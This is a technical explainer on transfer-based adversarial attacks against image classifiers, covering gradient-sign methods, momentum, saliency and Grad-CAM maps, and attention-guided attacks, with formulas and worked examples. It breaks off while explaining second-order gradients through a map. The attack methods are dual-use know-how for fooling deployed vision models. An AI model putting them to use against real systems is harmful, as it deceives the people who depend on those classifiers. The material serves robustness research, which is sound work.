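# Steering transfer attacks with a surrogate model's attention and saliency maps

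## Transfer attacks, and maps of what a network uses

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In image classification, the change is usually a faint pattern spread over the whole picture, and a person sees nothing wrong with the result. The name comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They altered photographs that the image classifier AlexNet had labelled correctly until it labelled each one "ostrich". They also found that a pattern computed for one network often fools another network that has a different number of layers or was trained on different images.

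In a transfer attack, the attacker computes a change to the input (the perturbation) using a model they have full access to (the surrogate model), then applies it to a model they can neither inspect nor query (the victim model). Researchers use these attacks to measure how robust a classifier is and to find weaknesses that different networks share. The usual difficulty is that a perturbation fitted closely to the surrogate has little effect on the victim. Some methods address this with maps of the image regions or internal features that the surrogate's decision depends on. They target the regions or features that the map marks as important, in the hope that other networks depend on the same ones.

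### What the attacker has to work with

In a "white-box" attack, the attacker has the victim model itself, including its weights and gradients. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, sort attacks on closed models by how much of the victim's output they use. Score-based attacks use its output scores, decision-based attacks use only the label it returns, and transfer-based attacks use no output at all. With scores or labels, an attacker can work by trial and error, submitting an image, checking the result, adjusting a few pixels and submitting it again.

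An attacker can also use a hybrid method, querying the victim many times and training a surrogate on its answers. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) objected in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* that this takes a huge number of queries on a dataset the size of ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used in most of this research. The hybrid also falls outside the zero-query setting. In a transfer attack proper, the attacker has the image, its true label and a surrogate trained without reference to the victim. The attacker gets no feedback, and so can't notice a failure and try again.

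The attack's success then depends on the two networks being similar in the relevant ways. The first measured transfer rates were modest. Szegedy and colleagues crafted perturbations on a small network for handwritten digits and fed the altered digits to a network with twice as many units per layer, which misclassified 6.6% of them. The rate was 20.3% when they transferred perturbations from the larger network to the smaller one. Random noise of greater average size caused no errors in either network, so even the lower rate reflects something the two had in common. Szegedy and colleagues also sought the smallest perturbation that would fool the surrogate, which left little margin for fooling a different model. Later attacks fix the size of the perturbation in advance and increase the surrogate's error as much as they can within that limit.

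### The perturbation budget

Written as a problem to solve, the attack looks for the image that maximises the surrogate's loss while staying close to the original:

$$\max_{x'} \; L(f(x'), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $y$ its true label, $x'$ the altered image and $f$ the surrogate. $L$ is the classification loss, nearly always cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the true class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6, so raising the loss lowers the probability of the true class. An attack that does this is untargeted, because any wrong answer counts as a success. A targeted attack instead lowers the loss for one chosen wrong class, the target class. The attacks described below are untargeted unless a target class is mentioned.

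The constraint is the perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, and its meaning depends on the norm $p$. The max norm, $L_\infty$, measures the largest change to any single colour value, regardless of how many values change. The $L_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. If all 150,528 colour values in a 224 by 224 pixel image change by 16, the max norm is 16, while the $L_2$ norm is $16\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 6,200.

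Most transfer research uses the max norm with a budget of 16/255, or 16 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The number goes back at least to *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), which kept its experiments to 16 or less because viewers see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all. This limit is a judgement made by looking at pictures, and there is no mathematical reason to choose 16 in particular.

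### Three ways to follow the gradient

The simplest attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

The input gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each colour value, the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. One backward pass through the network computes all of these rates. The sign function reduces each non-zero rate to +1 or −1, so every colour value with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by the full budget.

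The reason for discarding the size of the gradient comes from linear models, which multiply each input value by a weight and add up the products. Under a max-norm limit, each value can change by up to $\epsilon$ regardless of how much the others change, so the most damaging move shifts every value by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction set by its weight's sign. With $n$ values and weights of average magnitude $m$, this changes the model's score by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of values even though no single value moves further. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as the main cause of adversarial examples in deep networks too, because they thought such networks behave in a largely linear way. Their clearest example was a logistic regression that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, for which FGSM is exact. Shifts of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.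 These shifts are four times the limit now usual for photographs, although people can still read the digits.

A deep network is only roughly linear, and only over short distances. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each one. They called this the basic iterative method; the later literature calls it I-FGSM:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\big)\big\}$$

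The index $t$ counts the steps and $\alpha$ is the step size. Clip pulls back any colour value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from the original or has left the range from 0 to 255. Kurakin and colleagues moved each value by 1 per step and took 20 steps for a budget of 16. The common choice today is ten steps ($T = 10$) with $\alpha = \epsilon/T$, or 1.6/255. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out that this step size keeps the perturbation within the budget whatever the signs are, so clipping to the budget has no effect. Clipping to the budget is necessary in projected gradient descent (PGD), which is closely related to I-FGSM but starts from a random perturbation and leaves the step size free.

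The momentum version, MI-FGSM, comes from Dong and colleagues. It replaces the current gradient with a running total:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big\}$$

The total $g$ starts at zero. The denominator is the sum of the absolute values in the gradient. Raw gradients vary in size from step to step, and dividing by this sum puts them on the same scale. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the previous total carries over to the next step. At $\mu = 0$ the rule reduces to I-FGSM, and at $\mu = 1$ every past gradient counts equally. Dong and colleagues found that transfer was best near $\mu = 1$.

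Suppose the normalised gradient at one colour value is 3, −1 and 2 millionths over three steps. I-FGSM moves the colour value up, down and up again. With $\mu = 1$, the running totals are 3, 2 and 4 millionths, so MI-FGSM moves it up all three times. For a budget in the $L_2$ norm, the attacker divides $g$ by its Euclidean length instead of taking its sign.

FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM are gradient-only attacks, meaning that they follow the input gradient of the classification loss and use no map.

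### Overfitting the surrogate

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial images that a model misclassifies:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{x^{adv} \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x^{adv}) \ne y\big]$$

$\mathcal{A}$ is the set of adversarial images, $f$ is now whichever model is under test, and the bracket equals 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. By this measure, I-FGSM is nearly perfect on its own surrogate and poor on other models. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, perturbations crafted on ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, fooled ResNet-50 in 99.6% of cases. They fooled Inception-v3, a convolutional network with a different design, in 17.7% of cases. The rate was 7.5% on a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into patches and processes them with a quite different mechanism.

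Some of the gap surely comes from the difference between the architectures, but not all of it. In the same benchmark, the cruder single-step FGSM fools ResNet-50 less than half the time, yet it does better against Inception-v3, fooling it in 32.8% of cases. Optimising harder against the surrogate made the perturbation less effective against the victim. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting the surrogate, the same term they use when a model fits its training data too closely and does badly on new data.

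Dong and colleagues documented the effect in 2017 on 1,000 ImageNet images, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255. The table gives their attack success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Inception-v3 (surrogate) | Inception-v4 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3 | 28.2 | 25.3 |
| I-FGSM | 100.0 | 22.8 | 16.2 |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0 | 48.8 | 35.6 |

When the number of steps rose from one to ten, the success of I-FGSM on other models gradually fell, while that of MI-FGSM stayed high. "Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum" offers two explanations. The first is that networks trained on the same task draw similar boundaries between classes around a given image, but each network also has small regions where its answer changes and other networks' answers do not. An attack that greedily increases the surrogate's loss easily ends in such a region. Momentum steadies the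 direction, and successive steps of MI-FGSM did point in more similar directions than those of I-FGSM. The second is that steadier steps cancel out less, so the final perturbation has a larger $L_2$ norm within the same max-norm budget. The comparison does not separate the two explanations.

The analogy with training also suggests using more surrogate models, just as one would train on more data. Dong and colleagues ran MI-FGSM against three surrogates at once by averaging their raw class scores, and the resulting images fooled a held-out Inception-v3 87.9% of the time. With a single surrogate, momentum brings limited gains. In the 2026 benchmark, MI-FGSM with ResNet-50 as the surrogate had a success rate of 37.4% on Inception-v3 and 14.5% on the ViT.

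Papers sometimes define success rate differently. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines a "fooling rate" that counts only the adversarial images that already fool the surrogate. The difference is large for FGSM in the benchmark, where 492 of 1,000 images fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, and 328 fooled the victim, Inception-v3. If all 328 were among the 492, the fooling rate would be 67%, while the attack success rate is 33%. The two measures nearly coincide for I-FGSM, which almost never fails on the surrogate. The attack success rate also includes images that the victim would have misclassified without the attack. Dong and colleagues avoided this by using only images that all their models classified correctly.

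### Scoring the pixels

A saliency map scores each pixel or region of a picture by how much it contributes to the model's output. This gives an attack some information about what is in the picture, which neither momentum nor a set of surrogates provides. The oldest kind of saliency map for deep networks uses the same gradient that the attacks above compute, or nearly the same one.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear model, as the paper that introduced FGSM did a year later. In a linear model, the magnitude of a weight shows how important its pixel is. Near a particular image, a linear function approximates a deep network's score $S_c$ for class $c$, and its weights are the derivatives of $S_c$ with respect to the colour values. The saliency of a pixel is the largest absolute derivative among its three colours. If the derivatives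 for red, green and blue are 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1, the pixel's saliency is 0.7. A small change to a pixel with high saliency would strongly affect the class score.

A saliency map also shows roughly which pixels an attacker should change. FGSM and the map take the same kind of derivative, but FGSM keeps its sign and the map keeps its magnitude. (The attack differentiates the loss, which involves the scores of all classes, while the map differentiates the score of one.) So the map contains roughly what the sign function discards, and a method that puts it back into the attack uses the surrogate's gradient twice. This may or may not help on a different network.

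Raw gradients can be poor explanations because they describe the network's response to a tiny change, and so can be near zero for a feature that matters but whose effect has levelled off. Integrated gradients, a later method, instead averages the gradient along a straight path from a blank reference image to the real one, then multiplies each pixel's average by the change in that pixel.

Layer-wise relevance propagation avoids gradients. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the network's output as a fixed quantity of relevance and hand it down layer by layer until it reaches the pixels, with the total unchanged at every layer. In the basic rule, each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

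$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

$R_k$ is the relevance of neuron $k$, $a_i$ the activation of input neuron $i$, and $w_{ik}$ the weight between them. If a neuron has relevance 10 and its three inputs contributed 4, 2 and −1, for a total of 5, the inputs receive relevance 8, 4 and −2, which sums to 10. The negative share marks an input that worked against the result. The rule fails when the contributions sum to zero, so in practice it needs a correction. Bach and colleagues also acknowledged that many ways of sharing out relevance conserve the total, and that some of them are meaningless as explanations.

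### Grad-CAM

Most attacks that use a map of image regions take it from *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), which works on an internal layer of the network rather than on the pixels. For a given image, each of a convolutional layer's many channels produces a feature map, a small grid of activations that shows where the channel responds. The last convolutional layers work best because their channels respond to things like parts of objects and still preserve position.

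Grad-CAM first gives each channel a weight for the class in question. With $y^c$ for the score of class $c$ before the network converts scores into probabilities, and $A^k_{ij}$ for the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$, the weight is the average gradient over the $Z$ positions in the grid:

$$w_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative values to zero, an operation known as ReLU:

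$$M^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A^k\Big)$$

As a small example, suppose a layer has two channels, with two-by-two feature maps [[4, 0], [0, 2]] and [[0, 3], [1, 0]]. If the gradients of the class score for the first channel are 0.8, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the channel's weight is their average, 0.5. Suppose the second channel's weight is −0.4, so stronger activation there lowers the score. The weighted maps are [[2, 0], [0, 1]] and [[0, −1.2], [−0.4, 0]], and their sum is [[2, −1.2], [−0.4, 1]]. Setting the negative values to zero gives [[2, 0], [0, 1]], which shows strong support for the class at the top left and weaker support at the bottom right.

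Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because those regions probably belong to other objects in the picture. Without this step, the maps sometimes spread beyond the class they were meant to show. But the step also removes information. In the example, the top-right cell held clear evidence against the class, and it now looks the same as a cell with no evidence. An attack that uses the sign has to work with the weighted activations before the ReLU.

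The Grad-CAM map is coarse. For VGG and AlexNet it is a 14 by 14 grid, so each cell covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels when the map is stretched over a 224 by 224 image. But it separates classes well. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" covers the cat, while pixel-level gradient images for the two classes look almost alike. In a test of locating objects with VGG-16, boxes drawn around the map's hottest region were wrong for 56.5% of images, against 61.1% for boxes based on the input gradient. Both error rates are high, which is a reason for caution when an attack treats the map as a reliable outline of what matters. The choice of layer also matters, because in ResNets the maps from shallower layers separate classes much less well.

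### Attention maps are not attention weights

Attack papers commonly call the Grad-CAM heat map an attention map. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, for example, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) compute the map with the formula above, enlarge it to the size of the image, and call it an attention map for both convolutional networks and vision transformers.

The name "attention map" is confusing because transformers also have attention weights, which set how much each image patch draws on every other patch. An image of 224 by 224 pixels split into patches of 16 by 16 gives 196 patches, so every layer has many tables of at least 196 by 196 weights. The network computes these weights during the forward pass, before anyone picks a class to examine. An attention map is made afterwards by picking a class and using the gradient of its score to produce a heat map of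 the regions that support it. A patch can receive large attention weights and still have little effect on the score for "cat". An attention map can also be computed for every class in ResNet-50, which has no attention weights of this kind.

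## Why one model's map might help against another model

The attacker can compute a map for the surrogate but not for the victim, so using the surrogate's map against the victim requires an argument for why it might help. *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives a full version of that argument.

Attacks guided by these maps start from the idea that a classifier learns any signal that improves its accuracy. Some signals belong to the object, such as the shape of a bird's head, and most good classifiers will use them. Others are faint patterns that only one network happened to pick up. The gradient of the loss responds to both alike, so an attack that follows it puts part of the perturbation into features the victim hasn't learned. But networks trained for the same task should all depend heavily on the object. If so, the surrogate's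 map can show the attacker which features are shared, without any queries to the victim, and damaging those features should harm many networks. Wu, Su and colleagues (2020) reason the same way in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Samples via Attention*, and their attack prioritizes "critical features that are likely to be adopted by diverse architectures".

Every step here is an empirical claim, and some have much better evidence than others.

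### How much of a gradient is shared

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, tested the claim about gradients almost directly, although they studied explanations, not attacks. They trained 30 copies of ResNet-18 on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. The copies differed only in their random starting weights and in random choices during training, such as which images went into each batch. All reached 87% to 89% accuracy.

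For each test image, Woerl and colleagues computed the gradient of the class score in every copy. The average over the copies, $\mu$, is the part they share. The standard deviation at each pixel, $\sigma$, measures how much the gradient varies from copy to copy. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the two:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|_2}{\|\sigma\|_2}$$

The ratio was 0.59, so the variation between copies was about 70% larger than the shared part. Across three architectures and two datasets, the ratio ranged from 0.44 to 0.59. This strongly supports the claim that a plain gradient mixes shared and model-specific information. The model-specific share is probably larger in a real transfer attack, where the surrogate and the victim usually differ in architecture too.

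Averaging over $n$ networks improves the ratio by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, or about 5.5 for 30 networks. An attacker with only one surrogate can't do this, so it matters more that Grad-CAM was the most stable of the methods Woerl and colleagues tried. Its ratio on Imagenette was between 1.4 and 3.2 on the top layer, depending on the architecture, but only between 0.7 and 1.3 on a lower layer. The drop matters because some attacks take their map from the middle of the network.

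*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) reports that random initialisation has little effect on input gradients after training. This only appears to contradict Woerl and colleagues, because the experiment addressed a different question. It used artificial images in which one block contained a digit and another contained nothing that identified the class. The gradients of normally trained networks often highlighted the uninformative block, but not when the digit always appeared at the top. Leftover randomness from initialisation did not explain the misplaced gradients, so averaging over networks would not necessarily correct such errors.

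### Whether different networks depend on the same regions

The best-known evidence for shared attention is a figure in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced an attack on the heat map itself. The figure shows heat maps from VGG-19, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 for three photographs. The maps look alike, although the architectures are quite different. But the figure includes no measurement of the similarity, and three photographs are too few to show how common it is.

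In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2024) measured the similarity between saliency maps on ImageNet in two ways. Structural similarity compares the local patterns in two maps and equals 1 when the maps are identical. The overlap score takes the 500 most salient pixels in each map and divides the number of pixels the two sets share by the number that appear in either. The table shows some of their results. Swin-T is a transformer, and ConvNeXt-T is a recent convolutional network.

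| Networks compared | Map | Structural similarity | Overlap | Overlap after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ResNet-50s, different training images | Gradient | 0.163 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Two ResNet-50s, different training images | Grad-CAM | 0.872 | 0.110 | 0.158 |
| Two ResNet-50s, different training recipes | Gradient | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.092 |
| Two ResNet-50s, different training recipes | Grad-CAM | 0.729 | 0.070 | 0.165 |
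| ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 | Gradient | 0.141 | 0.053 | 0.112 |
| ResNet-50 and Swin-T | Gradient | 0.095 | 0.025 | 0.068 |
| ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T | Gradient | 0.102 | 0.035 | 0.079 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | Gradient | 0.201 | 0.047 | 0.100 |

An overlap of 0.061 means the two maps share about 57 of their 500 top pixels, and 0.025 means they share about 24. Two random selections of 500 pixels from a 224 by 224 image would share about 5. Maps from different networks therefore overlap more than chance would predict, but they share only a small fraction of their top pixels.

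The Grad-CAM results are harder to interpret. Ye and Farnia attribute the high structural similarity to the concentrated, block-like shape of these maps, which makes any two of them look alike. The overlap score, in contrast, can understate similarity. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 gives a 7 by 7 grid for a 224 by 224 image, so each cell covers 1,024 pixels and the top 500 can fit inside one cell. Two maps could both cover the same dog and still score close to zero because one peaks at the head and the other at the shoulder. Neither measure shows how often two maps pick out the same object. The Grad-CAM comparisons also cover only pairs of ResNet-50s, so they provide no evidence about a victim with another architecture.

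Smoothing roughly doubled the overlap between plain gradient maps, and in one case more than doubled it. The method, from *SmoothGrad* by Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), averages the map over many copies of the image with random noise added. Smilkov and colleagues conceded that they hadn't proved why this gives cleaner maps. The smoothed map can also differ from the original gradient, and Ye and Farnia prove an upper bound on the distance between them that grows in proportion to the noise. The difference makes the map a less accurate explanation of the surrogate, but it may help an attacker, since the lost detail could include the surrogate's peculiarities.

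Studies outside ImageNet have mixed results. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) compared Inception-v3 with DenseNet-121, two of the three networks in the figure by Chen and colleagues. Even two separately trained copies of Inception-v3 gave considerably different maps for the same medical image. Grad-CAM maps were the most similar across architectures and SmoothGrad maps the least, which is hard to reconcile with the benefit of smoothing on ImageNet. The ranking also depends on the methods compared and the measure used. A related study by Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, used structural similarity and found that a method called XRAI was the most consistent.

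Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, used six pretrained networks to predict people's ratings of how authentic AI-generated images seemed. Agreement between the maps of different architectures was generally weak, even where the networks predicted the ratings about equally well. This is weaker evidence about object-recognition networks, because an impression of authenticity can come from anywhere in a picture. For object recognition, *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) compares three vision transformers by eye. All three concentrated on the relevant object but weighted its parts and surroundings differently.

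Networks probably agree fairly well about which object matters, but much less about which pixels do. Even when they agree, their internal features may differ. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) compared networks with the same architecture but different random seeds, looking for groups of neurons in one that matched groups in the other. Layers near the input matched relatively well, but for deep networks the overall similarity was almost zero. The victim may therefore lack the internal feature that an attack suppresses in the surrogate. The attack can still work if the changed pixels disturb some other feature that the victim uses.

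### Agreement that comes from the picture

Maps can also agree because the saliency method mostly traces the outlines in a photograph. Such a method will give similar maps for every network, including one that has learned nothing.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network ought to change. The plain gradient map changed, but the map from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, did not. Integrated gradients maps still looked much like the originals, but the rank correlation between their signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Visual similarity is therefore weak evidence that two networks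 have learned the same thing, and the three photographs from Chen and colleagues show only visual similarity.

According to *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), only variants of the gradient and Grad-CAM passed these checks, which is reassuring for the many attacks that use Grad-CAM. Layer-wise relevance propagation did less well in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), where its map of a bird still showed the bird after several blocks of VGG-16 had random weights. A modified version removed much of that outline. Chen and colleagues make their heat maps with a descendant of layer-wise relevance propagation designed to separate classes better, so the original's failure is a reason to check the descendant too.

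A later reply, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), was less critical. All the methods it tested that leave backpropagation unmodified responded to random weights, and the scores depended on how the experimenters randomised the weights.

Passing the check shows that a map depends on what the surrogate has learned, but other networks may not have learned the same things. A map that fails might still help an attack by keeping the perturbation on the object. Dong, Han and colleagues (2020) found in *Robust Superpixel-Guided Attentional Adversarial Attack* that perturbing the background was less useful than perturbing the salient object. But if keeping the perturbation on the object is the map's only benefit, an attacker could get it from any outline of the object, without knowing what the surrogate depends on.

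### A first-order account of transfer

A short calculation shows what a map has to achieve. It is an illustration with invented numbers and comes from none of the papers. Let $g$ be the surrogate's input gradient for an image and $h$ the victim's. For a small enough perturbation $\delta$, the victim's loss rises by about $\sum_i h_i \delta_i$. With an FGSM step on the surrogate, this becomes:

$$\Delta L_{\text{victim}} \approx \epsilon \sum_i \mathrm{sign}(g_i)\, h_i$$

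A colour value adds $|h_i|$ to the sum if the two gradients have the same sign there, and subtracts it if they have opposite signs. Suppose an image has four colour values, with $g = (3, 2, -1, 1)$ and $h = (2, 1, 1, -1)$. In units of $\epsilon$, the full step raises the surrogate's loss by 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7 and the victim's by only 2 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 1. If the attacker changes only the first two values, where the surrogate's gradient is largest, the surrogate's loss rises by 5 and the victim's by 3. The attack becomes weaker on the surrogate and stronger on the victim, as the shared-feature argument predicts.

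An attacker who knew $h$ could raise the victim's loss by 5, so the full step achieves a fifth of the possible increase and the selective step achieves three fifths. Gu and colleagues describe a measure of transferability based on the same comparison, which divides the effect of a transferred perturbation on the victim by the effect of one crafted on the victim.

Selecting helps in this example because the two gradients disagree on exactly the values that the attacker leaves out. If $h$ were $(2, 1, -1, 1)$ instead, the full step would gain 5 and the selective step would still gain 3, so selecting would be a mistake.

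Random disagreement between networks isn't enough to make selection worthwhile either. Suppose the derivative of the loss with respect to one colour value is the sum of a shared part, equal to 1, and a network-specific part that is −2, 0 or 2 with equal probability, independently in each network. The derivative in any one network is then −1, 1 or 3, with an average of 1. The surrogate's derivative has the same sign as the shared part two times out of three, so following it raises the victim's loss by $\epsilon/3$ on average, while leaving the value unchanged gains nothing. If the attacker knew the sign of the shared part, the average gain would be $\epsilon$. Under the max norm, leaving this value unchanged doesn't let other values move further, as it would under an $L_2$ limit.

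This suggests that, under the usual max-norm budget, a map used only to select pixels helps only if it finds places where the victim's gradient consistently opposes the surrogate's. A method that improves the direction of the change can help at any pixel. The calculation covers only one small step, though. Over ten steps, changing one pixel alters the gradient at others, so selection might help in ways the sum above leaves out.

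A map of absolute values doesn't show the direction in which to change each pixel. If the surrogate's derivatives at two pixels are 3 and −2, and the victim's are −3 and 2, the two saliency maps are identical. Yet an FGSM step computed on the surrogate would lower the victim's loss by $5\epsilon$ and make the victim more confident in the right answer. Real networks are unlikely to be so opposed, but the example shows that similar maps do not guarantee transfer. The attacker still has to take the direction from the surrogate's gradient, which brings back much of the noise that Woerl and colleagues measured.

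### Whether a shifted map causes the error

Papers on guided attacks often show heat maps before and after the attack. In an example from Wang, Guo and colleagues, a perturbation crafted on VGG-16 moves the heat map off the object and onto unimportant areas, both in VGG-16 and in the victim, Inception-v3. This shift alone doesn't prove that the attack works by diverting the network's attention.

A shifted heat map may be a symptom of misclassification rather than its cause. A class's heat map depends on the score for that class and on the features behind it, so almost anything that destroys the score can also move the map. Chen and colleagues mention earlier work that presented a changed heat map as evidence of a successful attack, even though the attack's loss didn't include the map. Maps are also easy to manipulate directly. Woerl and colleagues cite a study in which tiny changes to the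 input produced arbitrary saliency maps.

A result from Chen and colleagues supports the same conclusion. All their map-based losses fooled the surrogate almost every time, but one transferred worse than an ordinary attack on the classification loss, so disturbing the surrogate's map was not sufficient for transfer in that case. A more convincing test of the causal claim would compare attacks that use the true map with attacks that use a shuffled map or a different image's map, at the same perturbation budget. If the attack transferred just as well with the wrong map, shared attention could not be the explanation.

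### Shared features that people do not perceive

The shared-feature argument assumes that the shared features are mostly those of the visible object. Ilyas and colleagues challenged this assumption in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). Their definitions use a task with two classes, labelled $y = -1$ and $y = 1$, and treat a feature as a function $\phi$ that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst perturbation within the budget:

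$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot \phi(x)\,] > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} y \cdot \phi(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A feature that satisfies only the first condition is non-robust. It helps a classifier on ordinary photographs, but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong class with a change that people barely see.

To show that networks rely on such features, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed training images towards a wrong class and relabelled each one with that class. A picture of a dog, altered so that a network classified it as a cat, was now labelled "cat". Nearly every label in the new training set looked wrong to a person, yet a new network trained only on these images classified unaltered test images far better than chance. The perturbations must have contained patterns that correlate with the classes in unaltered images too. Different networks trained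 on similar data tend to learn the same patterns, so a perturbation that exploits them works on many networks.

Like Ilyas and colleagues, whom they cite, Wang, Guo and colleagues start from the observation that classifiers learn imperceptible signals. But they call those signals model-specific noise, whereas Ilyas and colleagues consider them the reason that attacks transfer. Both could be partly right. Some faint patterns may reflect the training data and so recur in many networks, while others may result from chance in one training run. Woerl and colleagues found both a shared gradient and much variation across the 30 networks they trained, but their experiment did not separate visible from invisible features within the shared part.

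Non-robust features need not lie on the object, since a faint texture in the background can also predict the class. If an attack transfers partly through such background features, a mask that confines the perturbation to the object would discard part of what makes it transfer. Averaging gradients over damaged copies of an image to remove fine detail could do the same, because the surrogate and the victim may both rely on some of that detail.

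## Changing the attention map through the loss

The most direct way to use an attention map is to include it in the loss. A gradient-only attack often changes the surrogate's map as a side effect. In 2020, two groups published attacks that change it deliberately, choosing each step to alter or weaken the map for the correct class. If other networks rely on the same parts of the image, the attack should disrupt their maps too.

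### The Attention-guided Transfer Attack

The first of these is the Attention-guided Transfer Attack (ATA) by Wu and colleagues. It adds a regulariser to the attack. In training, a regulariser is an extra term in the loss that limits overfitting, and here it should limit overfitting to the surrogate. As Wang and colleagues summarise it in their 2026 benchmark, the term acts on the difference between the Grad-CAM maps of the original image and the altered one. The objective therefore has this general form:

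$$\max_{x'} \; L(f(x'), y) + \lambda \, D\big(M^y(x'), M^y(x)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

$M^y$ is the map for the correct class, $D$ is a measure of distance between two maps, and $\lambda$ weights the change in the map. When $\lambda = 0$, the attack is gradient-only.

The extra term can change which step the attack takes. As an invented example, suppose one step raises the surrogate's loss by 3 and moves the map by 0.5, while another raises the loss by 2 and moves the map by 2. A gradient-only attack takes the first step. With $\lambda = 1$ the totals are 3.5 and 4, so ATA takes the second. The second step raises the loss less but does more to disrupt the features behind the surrogate's answer, and Wu and colleagues expect other networks to share those features. In this example, ATA takes the second step whenever $\lambda$ is above 2/3.

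The map term is not enough on its own, because maximizing a distance rewards any change to the map, including one that weakens the attack. For the map [[2, 0], [0, 1]], setting every value to zero gives a squared distance of 4 + 1 = 5. Doubling every value also gives 5, though it would normally make the surrogate more confident in the right answer. The classification loss is needed to favor erasing the map over doubling it. It is also needed for the first step, because the attack starts from the unchanged map, where the squared distance is at its minimum of zero and has no slope.

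Wu and colleagues reported that ATA beat the best existing attacks on ImageNet classifiers, both on the surrogate and on unseen models. In the later benchmark, however, ATA's perturbations generated on ResNet-50 fooled each of the other models less than half the time.

### Differentiating through a map

To change the map, the attacker needs to know how it responds to each pixel. A Grad-CAM map already contains a gradient, so this means taking the gradient of a gradient. Before the ReLU step, the rate of change of the map with respect to the image $x$ has two parts:

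$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\sum_k w_k A^k = \sum_k \Big( w_k \frac{\partial A^k}{\partial x} + A^k \frac{\partial w_k}{\partial x} \Big)$$

The first part covers changes in the activations $A^k$ with the channel weights $w_k$ held fixed, and ordinary backpropagation computes it. The second part covers changes in the weights. Each $w_k$ is an average of first derivatives of the class score, so $\partial w_k / \partial x$ consists of second derivatives. To compute these, the software has to record the backward pass that produced the map and then backpropagate through it too.

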